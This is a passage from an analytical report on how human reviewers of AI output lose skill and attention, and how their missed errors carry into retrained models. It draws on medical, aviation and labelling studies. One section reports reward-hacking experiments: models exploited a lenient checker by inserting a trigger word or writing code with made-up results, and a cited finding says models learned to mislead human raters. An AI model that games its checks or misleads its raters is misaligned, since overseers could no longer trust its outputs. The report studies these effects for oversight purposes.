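Even that is too coarse to detect one period's loss. In the example, a period without practice lowers skill by 0.37 from 2.46 points, which reduces d′ by only about 0.12 and the hit rate from 50 to 45 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this fall, a firm would need about 7,000 faulty and 7,000 clean cases in each of two tests. It could reach that number by pooling the results of 70 reviewers who each judged 100 cases of each kind per test. It could also wait until reviewers had gone six periods without practice, when the hit rate would be 29 per cent and about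 300 cases of each kind would be enough.

A modeller who uses the result needs to keep to the scale on which the firm measured it. In this example, trained skill shrinks by 15 per cent per period, but the hit rate falls by only about 9 per cent. The hit rate also levels off at 13 per cent, the rate for untrained people, whereas the skill equation in the worked example lets it fall to zero. Putting 15 per cent directly into that equation would exaggerate the loss.

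### Detection rates in colonoscopy

The most direct field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Clinics routinely record the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. As part of a trial, the clinics then used it on some days and not on others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the introduction, they found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent of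 648 examinations done without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The patients had also changed. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, but was slightly younger, and adenomas are much less common in younger people. After the researchers adjusted for sex and age, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower in the later group. They could not fully adjust for why patients had come, because the reason was unknown for 37 per cent.

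Poland also suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, which freed clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Detection rates fell most at the clinics where they had initially been highest. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

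The results from examinations with AI also make it harder to separate lost skill from differences between patients. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. The drop could be due to chance. If it wasn't, either the doctors had lost enough skill to outweigh the software's help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

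Lower effort is another possibility. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which physicians reading mammograms detected less when they merely expected AI support. The clinics' data did not include inspection time, which would have been a useful measure of effort. The detection rate also cannot be converted to d′, because nobody knows how many patients had adenomas that the doctors missed.

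*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation. It counts the Polish study as the only direct evidence on deskilling, but two other colonoscopy studies examined the same question and found no decline.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which does not require laboratory confirmation.

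| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After the AI was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting level. Among the experienced doctors, three detected more than before and three detected less.

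The study does not rule out a sizeable loss. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The study also had no comparison group, so ordinary improvement over the years could have hidden some deskilling.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Unaided performance might therefore decline while doctors are using AI and recover after they stop. If so, the Norwegian doctors either started looking carefully again or relearned quickly, but we can't tell which from a single average for the whole last phase.

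The third study fits this account less well. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) compared 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 matched examinations without it at a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. Detection without AI did not decline, even though the centre used AI in its other rooms throughout. Doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors and was not randomised. Doctors could also have improved over the three years for unrelated reasons.

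Together, these studies support neither a zero rate of skill loss nor the 21 per cent relative decline that the Polish figures imply. A modeller should run the skill equation with both values.

### Losing a skill and never learning it

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes three ways AI can weaken independent ability. Deskilling is losing an ability a person already had. Never-skilling is failing to develop the ability because the AI does the work a person would have learned it from. Mis-skilling is learning something wrong from the AI's errors.

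These problems require different equations and remedies. A firm's average test score can fall because new reviewers never learned the work, even if no individual has lost any skill, so the firm must test the same people repeatedly to detect skill loss. Mis-skilled reviewers may practise a great deal and still miss the model's learned errors, because the precedents they practise on contain those errors.

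Airline pilots provide evidence of deskilling. Gan and Gan cite a simulator study by Casner and colleagues (2014), which found that pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control better than the cognitive skills needed to fly by hand. They also cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots by Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in which recent flying practice was a better predictor of how well pilots flew a manual approach than total experience or time since flight school. This fits a model of practice and disuse, but the study was observational, and pilots who fly often may also differ in other ways.

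The pilots' results also agree with a meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues (1998). According to Gan and Gan, it shows that unused cognitive and accuracy-based skills decay faster than physical ones. Reviewing is cognitive and depends on accuracy, so reviewers probably lose skill faster than people trained in a mainly physical task. But the meta-analysis concerns skills that people stop using, and reviewers who still judge some cases themselves get some practice.

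The best-known experiment with students concerns learning rather than loss of skill. Park and colleagues report that in a study by Bastani and colleagues (2025), students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 during four 90-minute sessions later scored 17 per cent lower on exams without AI than students who had no access. A version that gave hints instead of answers eliminated the difference. The 17 per cent is a gap between two groups, so the lower-scoring students may still have known more after the sessions than before.

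Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar experiment with people learning a programming library. Gan and Gan report that AI assistance affected how much participants learned, and that the effect depended on how they interacted with the AI. They treat this as evidence about how skills form, not about how fast an experienced checker loses them. For a firm, both experiments are relevant to training new reviewers, but neither measures how fast reviewers forget.

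### Four decay rates from four data points

Park and colleagues nevertheless fitted a speed of forgetting to each of four fields. They assumed that skill shrinks by a constant proportion per unit of time and calculated

rate of loss = −ln(1 − decline) / time

For the Polish doctors, whose detection rate fell by 21 per cent in relative terms, this gives −ln(0.79)/12, or 0.020 per week. The half-lives in the table follow from the fitted rates.

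| Group | Decline used | Time | Rate of loss | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students using GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session | 15 sessions |
| Doctors using AI in colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week | 8 months |
| Users of satellite navigation | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month | 6 years |
| Airline pilots | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month | 29 years |

Park and colleagues say the rates differ by a factor of about 25, but they compare a per-session rate with a monthly one. If both rates are monthly, the doctors alone lose skill more than 40 times as fast as the pilots.

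In the worked example, skill would take about six years to fall from 0.8 to 0.2 at the doctors' rate and about 250 years at the pilots' rate.

The four figures for decline measure different things. The students' figure is a gap between groups. For the navigation users, Park and colleagues describe a correlation of −0.68 between use of the aid and spatial memory as consistent with a decline of about 30 per cent. A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, so it does not show how far either has fallen.

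The estimate for pilots equates a 38 per cent failure rate on basic tasks with a 38 per cent loss of ability. The justification given is that nearly all the pilots could once do the tasks. But if most had started just above the pass mark, a small decline could have made 38 per cent of them fail. The 240 months represent a career of using autopilots, not the time between two tests.

The figure for doctors is the closest to a measured decline, but its timing is doubtful. Park and colleagues describe the exposure to AI as continuous, although doctors used it in only 734 of the 1,382 later examinations. The 22.4 per cent is an average over the whole later period. If skill fell steadily, doctors reached that level about halfway through, and the rate of loss would be roughly twice as high as if they had reached it at the end.

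Even accurate measurements of decline could not test the model, because each field has only one, and any curve with one adjustable parameter can pass through a single point. The doctors' 21 per cent decline fits a constant proportional loss, which would reach 64 per cent in a year. It fits a straight line equally well, and the loss would then reach 91 per cent. It also fits an immediate drop in effort with no further change, which would leave the loss at 21 per cent. Park and colleagues acknowledge that these fits have "zero degrees of freedom" but argue that they are valuable because they show one model structure to be consistent with different fields. However, the formula can reproduce any single decline, so it would also have been consistent with four quite different ones. A second test after six months would have been more informative than another field.

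### The speed of relearning

The learning-to-loss ratio also requires a speed of learning, which these four calculations do not provide. Park and colleagues set this speed to 1 for estimation, and the formula for the rate of loss does not use it. Their simulations of the collapse use 0.05.

They estimate learning speed from PISA school test scores. The OECD average scores did not narrow the estimate, because learning speeds from 0.0001 to 0.1 fitted them about equally well. Scores from 15 individual countries gave 0.013, with a confidence interval from 0.008 to 0.038. Dividing that interval by the fitted forgetting speed of 0.004 gives a learning-to-loss ratio between 2 and 9.5. In the worked example, with every label audited, a ratio of 2 leaves no skilled state, while a ratio of 9.5 gives a stable skill of 0.93. The estimate also describes pupils learning mathematics, not adults regaining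 a skill they once had.

Park and colleagues report no decline among the students who received only hints, yet they cite this group as preliminary support for their predictions about recovery, saying that those who kept practising "recovered fully".

Huang and Vishnoi also hold the speed of learning fixed when they explain how to fit their model. They estimate a learner's skill as 1 minus the square root of the average loss on tasks done without AI. They then calculate how much skill the learner should have gained from practice in each period, and attribute any shortfall to forgetting. In the first period of their invented data, the learner should have gained 0.050 but instead lost 0.020, so forgetting must have removed 0.070.

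The expected gain depends on the assumption that the learning speed is 1 per period. If practice were only a tenth as effective, the same data would imply that forgetting is 10.7 times as strong as learning, instead of 2.4 times, and the saddle between the two end states would move from a reliance of 0.10 to 0.02. The choice of period also matters, because a speed of 1 per week is much faster than 1 per month.

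The data could in principle show both how fast reviewers lose skill and how fast they regain it, because the balance of practice and disuse changes with reliance. But in ordinary records, reliance usually rises as skill falls, which makes the two effects difficult to separate. To separate them, someone has to vary reliance independently of skill.

### A study that would measure both speeds

Gan and Gan propose giving an AI checker to teams one after another in a random order. Researchers would test each team without AI before it receives the checker and at intervals afterwards, and record practice, training and reliance on the checker. Teams still waiting for the checker would show what happens over the same months without it. In a second randomised comparison, researchers would give some teams extra training to test whether replacing the lost practice prevents the decline in skill. Real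 outages are a poor substitute for such tests, because the event that disables a checker may also make the cases harder.

To measure relearning, the study would need another stage, in which researchers take the AI away from randomly chosen reviewers and test them repeatedly as they recover. Offering a bonus for accuracy in some tests would help to distinguish lost effort from lost skill. Reviewers whose performance returns at once with the bonus still had the skill, while those who improve only over weeks of unaided work are relearning it. A few reviewers should take fewer tests than the others, since judging test cases without AI is itself practice.

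The results would directly give the speeds of forgetting and learning in the skill equation. Suppose reviewers who leave all the judging to the AI for a month drop from catching 80 per cent of seeded errors to 70 per cent, with no change in their false-alarm rate. The speed of forgetting is then ln(0.8/0.7), or 0.13 per month. Suppose other reviewers, whose skill has dropped to 50 per cent, reach 60 per cent after a month of fully unaided work. The share of errors they miss has fallen from 50 to 40 per cent, so the speed of learning is ln(0.5/0.4), or 0.22 per month. The learning-to-loss ratio is 1.7, which is too low for a skilled state in the worked example.

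After one month, with 400 seeded errors in each test, spread across all the reviewers, the researchers could show that relearning had occurred, but could only narrow its speed to between about 0.06 and 0.4 per month. For a more precise answer, they would need to continue for several months and start with reviewers at different levels of skill. Reviewers who have dropped to a skill of 0.2 will at first regain it faster than those at 0.5 if beginners learn fastest, but more slowly if learning builds on existing skill. This comparison would help a modeller choose between the two skill rules.

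A study of the same reviewers could also test whether reliance creates two end states, as Huang and Vishnoi predict. For learners near the fitted boundary between the basins, a short delay in AI access or some required practice should change which end state they reach. It would count against the theory if a learner's side of the boundary did not predict later unaided performance, if early reliance made no difference among people who started with equal skill, or if a better AI did not lower the boundary.

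## Measuring reviewers' attention and what the model learns from their mistakes

The long-run outcome of the loop between reviewers and model depends on more than the learning-to-loss ratio. A modeller also needs to know how reviewers' effort falls as errors become rare, how much of a missed error carries over to the next model, and whether reviewers can see the errors that carry over. A firm's approval logs reflect all of these factors at once, so their effects are hard to separate.

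### How attention falls as errors become rare

Psychologists have studied attention to rare errors mostly through search tasks, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. When the share of images containing a target fell from half to 1 per cent, the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 per cent. A Hill curve through these two results has an n of about 0.4, making it nearly as gradual as the curve from the mammogram study, which has an n of 0.3.

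Other search experiments also suggest a gradual response. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that when people looked for several targets at once, the more common a target was, the better they did on it. Across 62 comparisons, Caruso and colleagues found that people's reluctance to report a target grew roughly in proportion to the drop in its frequency. But in most of these comparisons the rare targets appeared in 2 to 5 per cent of cases, and few studies went below 1 per cent, where a collapse would begin. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, so the published average may be too high.

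Without feedback on their accuracy, people who sort items into categories sometimes widen their definition of a rare category. A reviewer who seldom sees a real error might then start "correcting" borderline invoices that were right. This would keep her in practice but add wrong labels.

Attention also depends on how steady the AI's reliability is. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 40 people operated a flight simulation while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. They were much worse at noticing the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. The effort curve in the worked example depends only on the current caught-error rate, so it omits this effect.

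People reviewing AI output miss many errors even when errors are common. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. In about a quarter of their judgements, the rating was a planted error. They caught 44 per cent of these errors and wrongly rejected 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They caught 55 per cent of errors that were four points off, but only 29 per cent of those two points off. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people checking an AI agent's work missed small errors with large consequences. A new interface helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

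### A gradual curve with a cut-off

Reviewers can also choose to approve an answer unread. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this choice. A worker receives an AI draft that contains an error with probability q, and decides how long to check it. Finding an error takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of not yet having found it shrinks exponentially. A found error takes R minutes to repair, and a missed one costs c minutes later. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute of expected later cost, so

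checking time = κ ln(q/q₀), with q₀ = κ/(c − R)

when q is above q₀. Below q₀, the worker doesn't check at all.

If κ is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, the cut-off is 0.85 per cent. At an error rate of 1.7 per cent, the worker checks for 3.5 minutes and finds half of the errors. At 8.5 per cent, the worker checks for 11.5 minutes and finds nine tenths. In both cases, 0.85 per cent of the drafts go out with an error. A better AI therefore saves checking time, but the finished work has fewer errors only once the AI's error rate falls below the cut-off and the worker stops checking.

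The cut-off depends on the job as well as the person. *Queue & AI* (2026) derives the same shape of curve and shows that a backlog raises the cut-off, because reviewers' time becomes more valuable. Pay based on accuracy has a similar effect, because careful review improves accuracy less when the AI makes fewer errors. If a reviewer catches 80 per cent of errors instead of 40, the accuracy of the final output rises by 4 points when the AI errs in 10 per cent of cases, but by only 0.2 points when it errs in 0.5 per cent. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that if pay depends only on accuracy, the amount needed to sustain effort grows without limit as AI errors disappear.

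Lijo's curve has no S-shape above the cut-off, but the cut-off alone can create two end states. Suppose the reviewers in the worked example do a share 1 − v₀/v of the judging when the caught-error rate v is above v₀, and none when it is below. With v₀ at 1 per cent, they do half the judging when they catch errors in 2 per cent of outputs, as before. If auditors check every label, skill again settles at 0.8. But if skill drops below 0.5, it keeps falling until reviewers stop checking and lose their remaining skill. The skilled state disappears suddenly when the new-error rate falls below 2.25 per cent.

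Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer that compared drafts with company filings. As the stated error rate rose, the reviewer switched from checking almost nothing to checking almost everything. When told that errors were a tenth as common as they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of the drafts, compared with none when it was told the true rate. The test used one AI model with explicit costs in its instructions, so the result is weak evidence about how people would behave.

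If reviewers do have such cut-offs, a group's average effort can hide them. Suppose ten reviewers each stop checking completely when the AI's error rate falls below their own cut-off, and the cut-offs are spread between 0.5 and 5 per cent. As the AI improves, average effort falls gradually, but when it reaches one half, five reviewers are getting full practice and five are getting none. A firm therefore has to measure each reviewer's effort separately. To measure effort at very low error rates, it can give randomly chosen reviewers batches from which someone has already removed most errors, and count how many of the remaining errors they catch.

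### Random mistakes and shared ones

The next model learns more from reviewers' mistakes when the mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose reviewers mislabel 20 of 100 invoices for new roofs as repairs. If the 20 have nothing in common, a model that learns the most frequent label for new roofs still learns the right one. If the 20 are all the invoices for flat roofs, the model can learn to label every new flat roof as a repair.

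Experiments on reinforcement learning show a similar contrast. In this training, a model produces several answers, a checker marks each right or wrong, and the model becomes more likely to give answers like those marked right. The checkers in these experiments are programs or AI models, but a person's approval can also serve as the mark.

For random errors, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a threshold from J, the share of right answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Training eliminates wrong answers if J is positive and makes them dominant if J is negative. Reviewers with a skill of 0.8 who reject 2 per cent of right answers have a J of 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78. If their skill falls to 0.1, J is still 0.08, so the model still improves, but about a tenth as fast.

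Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and found that random errors mostly slow learning. One model scored 72 per cent on a mathematics test when 40 per cent of the questions had reversed marks, compared with 76 per cent with correct marks. In one exception, another model collapsed when 30 per cent of the marks were reversed, although J was still positive.

Errors that follow a pattern can do far more damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word, and its accuracy levelled off too low. When the word was "python", the model began writing code with made-up results. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent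 with a correct checker. Such a collapse can happen even if the checker rarely accepts a wrong answer at the start, so an average error rate measured before training would not have predicted it.

Systematic wrong rejections only delayed learning, because the model learned to avoid the rejected format. The invoice loop lacks this protection because a reviewer who wrongly rejects a category also supplies a different one, which the next model learns from.

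A shared bias is not always harmful, though. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that reviewers who work under the same conditions can shift their judgements in the same direction, and that a model will probably learn the shift. But in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), systematically shifted ratings barely changed a model's average accuracy, which stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, whereas randomising half of the ratings lowered it from 0.84 to 0.76. A reviewer who rates everything slightly too high still ranks good answers above bad ones, so a shared mistake matters most when it makes a wrong answer look better than a right one.

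### How much one retraining passes on

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied how people's mistakes carry over into a model. They first analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous ones. Taking the majority of seven answers increased the misses, as majority voting does when the chance of a correct answer is below one half.

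They then ran a field experiment with 290 users of a medical labelling platform. In one condition, labels that combined nine people's yes-or-no answers missed 28 per cent of the cancerous cells, and image classifiers trained on these labels missed 24 per cent. At most, about 86 per cent of the labels' miss rate was passed on to the classifiers. The true share is probably lower, since the classifiers would have missed some cells even with perfect labels.

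The model in the worked example copied every wrong label that auditors left. If it copied only 86 per cent of them at each retraining, the effect would be the same as auditing roughly another 14 per cent of the labels. With 2 per cent audited, reviewers would keep a skill of 0.78 and total error would settle at about 5 per cent, whereas the original version collapsed and ended at 56 per cent. But the experiment covered only one round of training, and a model that has already learned a consistent mistake may pass it on almost completely.

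*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tests something closer to a reviewer who approves the model's own mistakes. The researchers replaced correct answers with wrong ones that a model had produced. Accuracy was 8 to 10 per cent lower than with clean data, and no better than when the model earned rewards only for correct formatting. They attribute this to a loop in which training reinforces the model's existing errors. Gupta and Joshi note that 16.4 per cent of the supposedly wrong answers were right, so the true damage may be somewhat greater.

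Many language models also learn from comparisons in which a person chooses the better of two answers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to make such choices and then explain them, but sometimes presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. The participants failed to notice 91 per cent of these 200 swaps.

Wu then trained reward models, which predict people's choices, on data with some of the choices reversed. Reversing 10 per cent at random lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average gap between its scores for better and worse answers halved when about 16 per cent were reversed, and a larger model's gap halved at about 33 per cent. Which choices were reversed mattered more than how many. Reversing the 30 per cent with the clearest winners left the signal largely intact, while reversing the 30 per cent that were closest nearly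 destroyed it. Real mistakes are probably more like reversals of close comparisons, since *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that people disagree most about complex or ambiguous prompts.

### Errors that survive review

Review also changes which errors remain. Suppose half of a model's errors are easy to spot and half are hard, and reviewers catch 95 per cent of the easy ones and 45 per cent of the hard ones. Overall, they catch 70 per cent. Of the errors they miss, 92 per cent are hard. If the next model's errors have the same mix as the missed ones, the same reviewers will catch only 49 per cent of them, a drop of 21 points, although they are as skilled and attentive as before.

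Gupta and Joshi report a similar pattern for an automatic checker that had no answer key. The share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68 to 17 per cent as the model producing the answers became stronger. This happened because the errors became harder to recognise, not because the checker got worse.

Training on approval can therefore raise approval faster than correctness. Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each prompt and used a reward model to choose the best. When the reward model was trained on data with half of the choices reversed, its scores still rose as it chose from more answers, while a reward model trained on clean data showed no improvement. In a case Gupta and Joshi describe, weak software tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on new problems barely changed. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that such tests did not make faulty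 programs more common on average, although close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs.

These experiments use automatic judges. For human judges, Wu cites a finding that language models can learn to mislead people through training on human feedback. Experiments with software tests don't measure how fast this happens in ordinary review, so a modeller shouldn't take the rate from them.

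Reviewers can also come to share the model's errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports experiments in which people picked up an AI's bias and a warning reduced the effect. Reviewers are also likely to miss omissions. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), AI models that looked for planted defects in an answer key caught added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. The paper also cites a study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2 per cent of AI-written clinical notes, while a calibrated automated reviewer found errors in 24.4 per cent. Without an independent answer key, the difference could mean that the clinicians missed errors or that the automated reviewer applied a stricter standard.

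### Half a million bookkeeping decisions

*Knowing What You Know*, by Sinha and Pandey, shows how much of this we can learn from a real log. The study covers 541,621 decisions by 483 bookkeepers on the accounting platform, 71 per cent of them unchanged approvals. It measures quality by whether a correction survives, meaning that no other reviewer later overturns it.

Sinha and Pandey treated each combination of a bookkeeper and a client as a pair, and found two groups among the pairs in which the bookkeeper rarely revised their own decisions. In 1,211 pairs, 99.2 per cent of corrections survived, while in 577 pairs only 5.2 per cent did. They describe the bookkeepers in the second group as overconfident.

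Part of this gap arises because the researchers sorted the pairs by survival rate, with a cutoff of 85 per cent. The overconfident pairs also seem to have made few corrections. Elsewhere, the study reports that between 98.5 and 99.4 per cent of corrections survived. If both results cover the same corrections, the 577 pairs made at most about 1.6 per cent of them, or roughly four each. If a colleague overturned a pair's only correction, that pair's survival rate would be zero.

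Survival hardly changed with tenure, from a bookkeeper's first week to after the sixteenth. Sinha and Pandey conclude that quality is a stable trait. But steady survival neither shows nor rules out a loss of skill, because it covers only the corrections bookkeepers make, not the errors they approve. If a bookkeeper catches 80 of 100 errors in her first month and 40 of 100 a year later, and every correction she makes is right, her survival is 100 per cent both times.

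The corrections that do count survive if nobody overturns them, which can happen because they are right, because no colleague checked them, or because colleagues share the same mistaken belief. Tenure also means the time since a bookkeeper first worked on a particular client's books, so someone with twenty years of experience starts at week zero with each new client.

The platform's use of majority answers is another obstacle, because one bookkeeper's decline would show up in what the model learns only if many others declined too.

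Sinha and Pandey also simulated sending people only the 20 per cent of transactions where the AI was most likely to be wrong. Bookkeepers had changed 92.5 per cent of these, but 29.1 per cent of all corrections were in the rest, which the system would approve automatically. On these figures, about 7.6 per cent of all transactions would go through with the AI's answer even though a bookkeeper had changed it, and future logs would not record the disagreement.

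### What approval logs cannot separate

The correction rate in a log depends on how many outputs contain an error that a skilled reviewer could catch, how many outputs reviewers examine, and how skilled those reviewers are. For simplicity, the worked example left attention out of the caught-error rate. The three firms in the table have the same correction rate.

| Outputs with a catchable error | Share of outputs examined | Reviewer skill | Corrections in the log | Catchable errors approved |
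|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 100% | 0.8 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 50% | 0.8 | 2% | 3% |
| 5% | 80% | 0.5 | 2% | 3% |

The firm whose reviewers examine half of the outputs needs to restore their attention, while the one whose reviewers have a skill of 0.5 needs to retrain them. Hidden errors don't appear in the log, so any of the three firms could also have many of them.

Tracking the log over time does not distinguish a better model from worse reviewing. If corrections fall from 2 to 1 per cent, the model may have halved its errors, or reviewers may have halved their attention or lost half their skill. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether reviewers spend less time on each decision while their approval rate stays the same. That can justify a closer look, but experts also decide quickly. On the accounting platform, the overconfident pairs scored 76.2 and the reliable ones 70.1 on a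 measure based on speed, consistency and few self-corrections.

### Seeded errors, blind second reviews and audits

Because the firm knows how many errors it seeded, it can calculate the share that reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 100 seeded errors during normal work, and their skill, measured in a test without the AI, is 0.8. They are then examining about half of the outputs. If the log shows corrections in 2 per cent of outputs, catchable errors occur in about 2/0.4 = 5 per cent. With only 100 seeded errors, the 95 per cent range for this estimate is about 4 to 6.5 per cent.

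The two catch rates can be compared only if their false-alarm rates are similar, and even d′ does not fully correct for differences in how readily people flag errors. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) told 31 security officers to change how readily they raised an alarm, and d′ fell when they did so more readily.

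The seeded errors also have to resemble real ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in scientific papers, suggests estimating the catch rate separately for each type of error. If reviewers catch a tenth of the seeded errors of one type, the firm assumes there are ten times as many real errors of that type as reviewers found. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past errors, which look natural. But somebody caught those errors, so using them will make reviewers look more attentive than they are.

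Seeding can change attention as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T that appeared in 25 of 250 ordinary displays. Some students also saw 50 extra displays, all containing a T, mixed in with the ordinary ones. This raised the overall frequency of Ts from 10 to 25 per cent, and these students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. When there were two different targets, the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. A firm that seeds heavily will therefore overestimate normal attention, mainly for the kinds of error it seeds. To correct for this, it can seed randomly chosen groups at several low rates and use the results to estimate the catch rate without seeding.

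In a blind second review, another person judges the same outputs without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's decision. The overlap between the errors they find can be used to estimate the total number of errors. If one reviewer finds 200 errors, the other finds 300, and 120 are the same, the estimate is 200 × 300/120 = 500. This assumes that the reviewers miss errors independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, the overlap is larger and the estimate is too low. For example, an overlap of 160 would give an estimate of 375. Adding AI reviewers may not help much, since Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading AI judges provided about as much independent information as two.

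Only an audit against an independent source can count errors that every reviewer misses. The audit has to include a random sample of approved outputs, and a sample with no errors has to be large to show that the error rate is low. Lijo calculates that the firm would need to audit 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 0.85 per cent.

The firm can also use the audit to measure whether reviewers can see learned errors. It can mix the wrong approvals it found with correct outputs and have skilled reviewers check them without the AI's help, some working from the accounting rules and others from last year's approvals. If those using the rules catch 70 per cent of the learned errors and those using last year's approvals catch 10 per cent, reviewers are missing errors because they rely on past approvals, and the firm can fix much of the problem by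 changing what they consult.

To measure how many of the reviewers' errors the model learns, the firm can train two test versions, one on the reviewers' labels and one on the same cases with audited labels. Comparing the two on new, independently checked cases shows which errors come from the reviewers. The firm can also make two more copies of the audited data and change the same number of labels in each, at random in one and in a consistent pattern in the other. It can then train a model on each copy, retrain that model several times on its own approved outputs, and see whether the planted errors fade or persist.

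## Noticing that a threshold is near

Reviewers' approval rate, how often they agree with each other and the number of errors they catch can all improve while oversight gets worse. Many firms watch these figures because their review software already records them, whereas tests and audits cost money.

### Figures that improve as reviewers get worse

Suppose 5 per cent of a model's outputs contain an error that a skilled reviewer could catch, and two people review every output separately. If each catches 80 per cent of the errors, each approves 96 per cent of the outputs, and they agree on 98.4 per cent. If each catches only 10 per cent, each approves 99.5 per cent, and they agree on 99.1 per cent. The approval and agreement rates both look better in the second case, although each reviewer approves errors in 4.5 per cent of outputs instead of 1 per cent.

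Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, would reveal this decline because it falls from 0.79 to 0.10. But it doesn't help detect learned errors, because both reviewers may approve the same ones.

A rising approval rate is just as ambiguous. Park and colleagues cite data on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, whose users accepted 30 per cent of its suggestions at first and 34 per cent six months later. They treat this as evidence that capable AI leads people to delegate, but acceptance would also rise if the suggestions had improved or programmers had learned to ask for better ones.

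Seeded errors, unaided tests and random audits don't have this fault, because their results get worse when reviewers do. In the worked example with 2 per cent of labels audited, checking 300 randomly chosen approvals would have revealed one or two wrong ones at the start and about 16 after ten retrainings, even though the caught-error rate fell.

Even a good measure can mislead a firm that looks only at the average. Lambiotte simulated groups that started with 70 per cent of people using AI and an average skill of 0.6. Some groups ended with everyone using AI and others with nobody using it, depending on who had the skill. The skill of people working without AI affected the outcome about three times as much as the skill of AI users, which was fading. Across the runs that began with 70 per cent using AI, average skill predicted the outcome 86 per cent of the time. A calculation that tracked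 the two groups separately, along with the spread of skill among non-users, was right 97 per cent of the time.

### Slower recovery near a threshold

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for a warning that works even if nobody knows where the threshold is. They measure how quickly a system recovers from small disturbances.

Suppose a busy month lowers reviewers' skill slightly below its equilibrium. If x is the distance from equilibrium, then

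next x = φ × current x + new shock, with φ = e^(−λT)

where λ is the speed of recovery and T is the time between measurements. As a system gradually approaches a threshold at which its equilibrium disappears, λ falls towards zero and φ rises towards 1. *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down* describes this as a tendency towards infinitely slow recovery.

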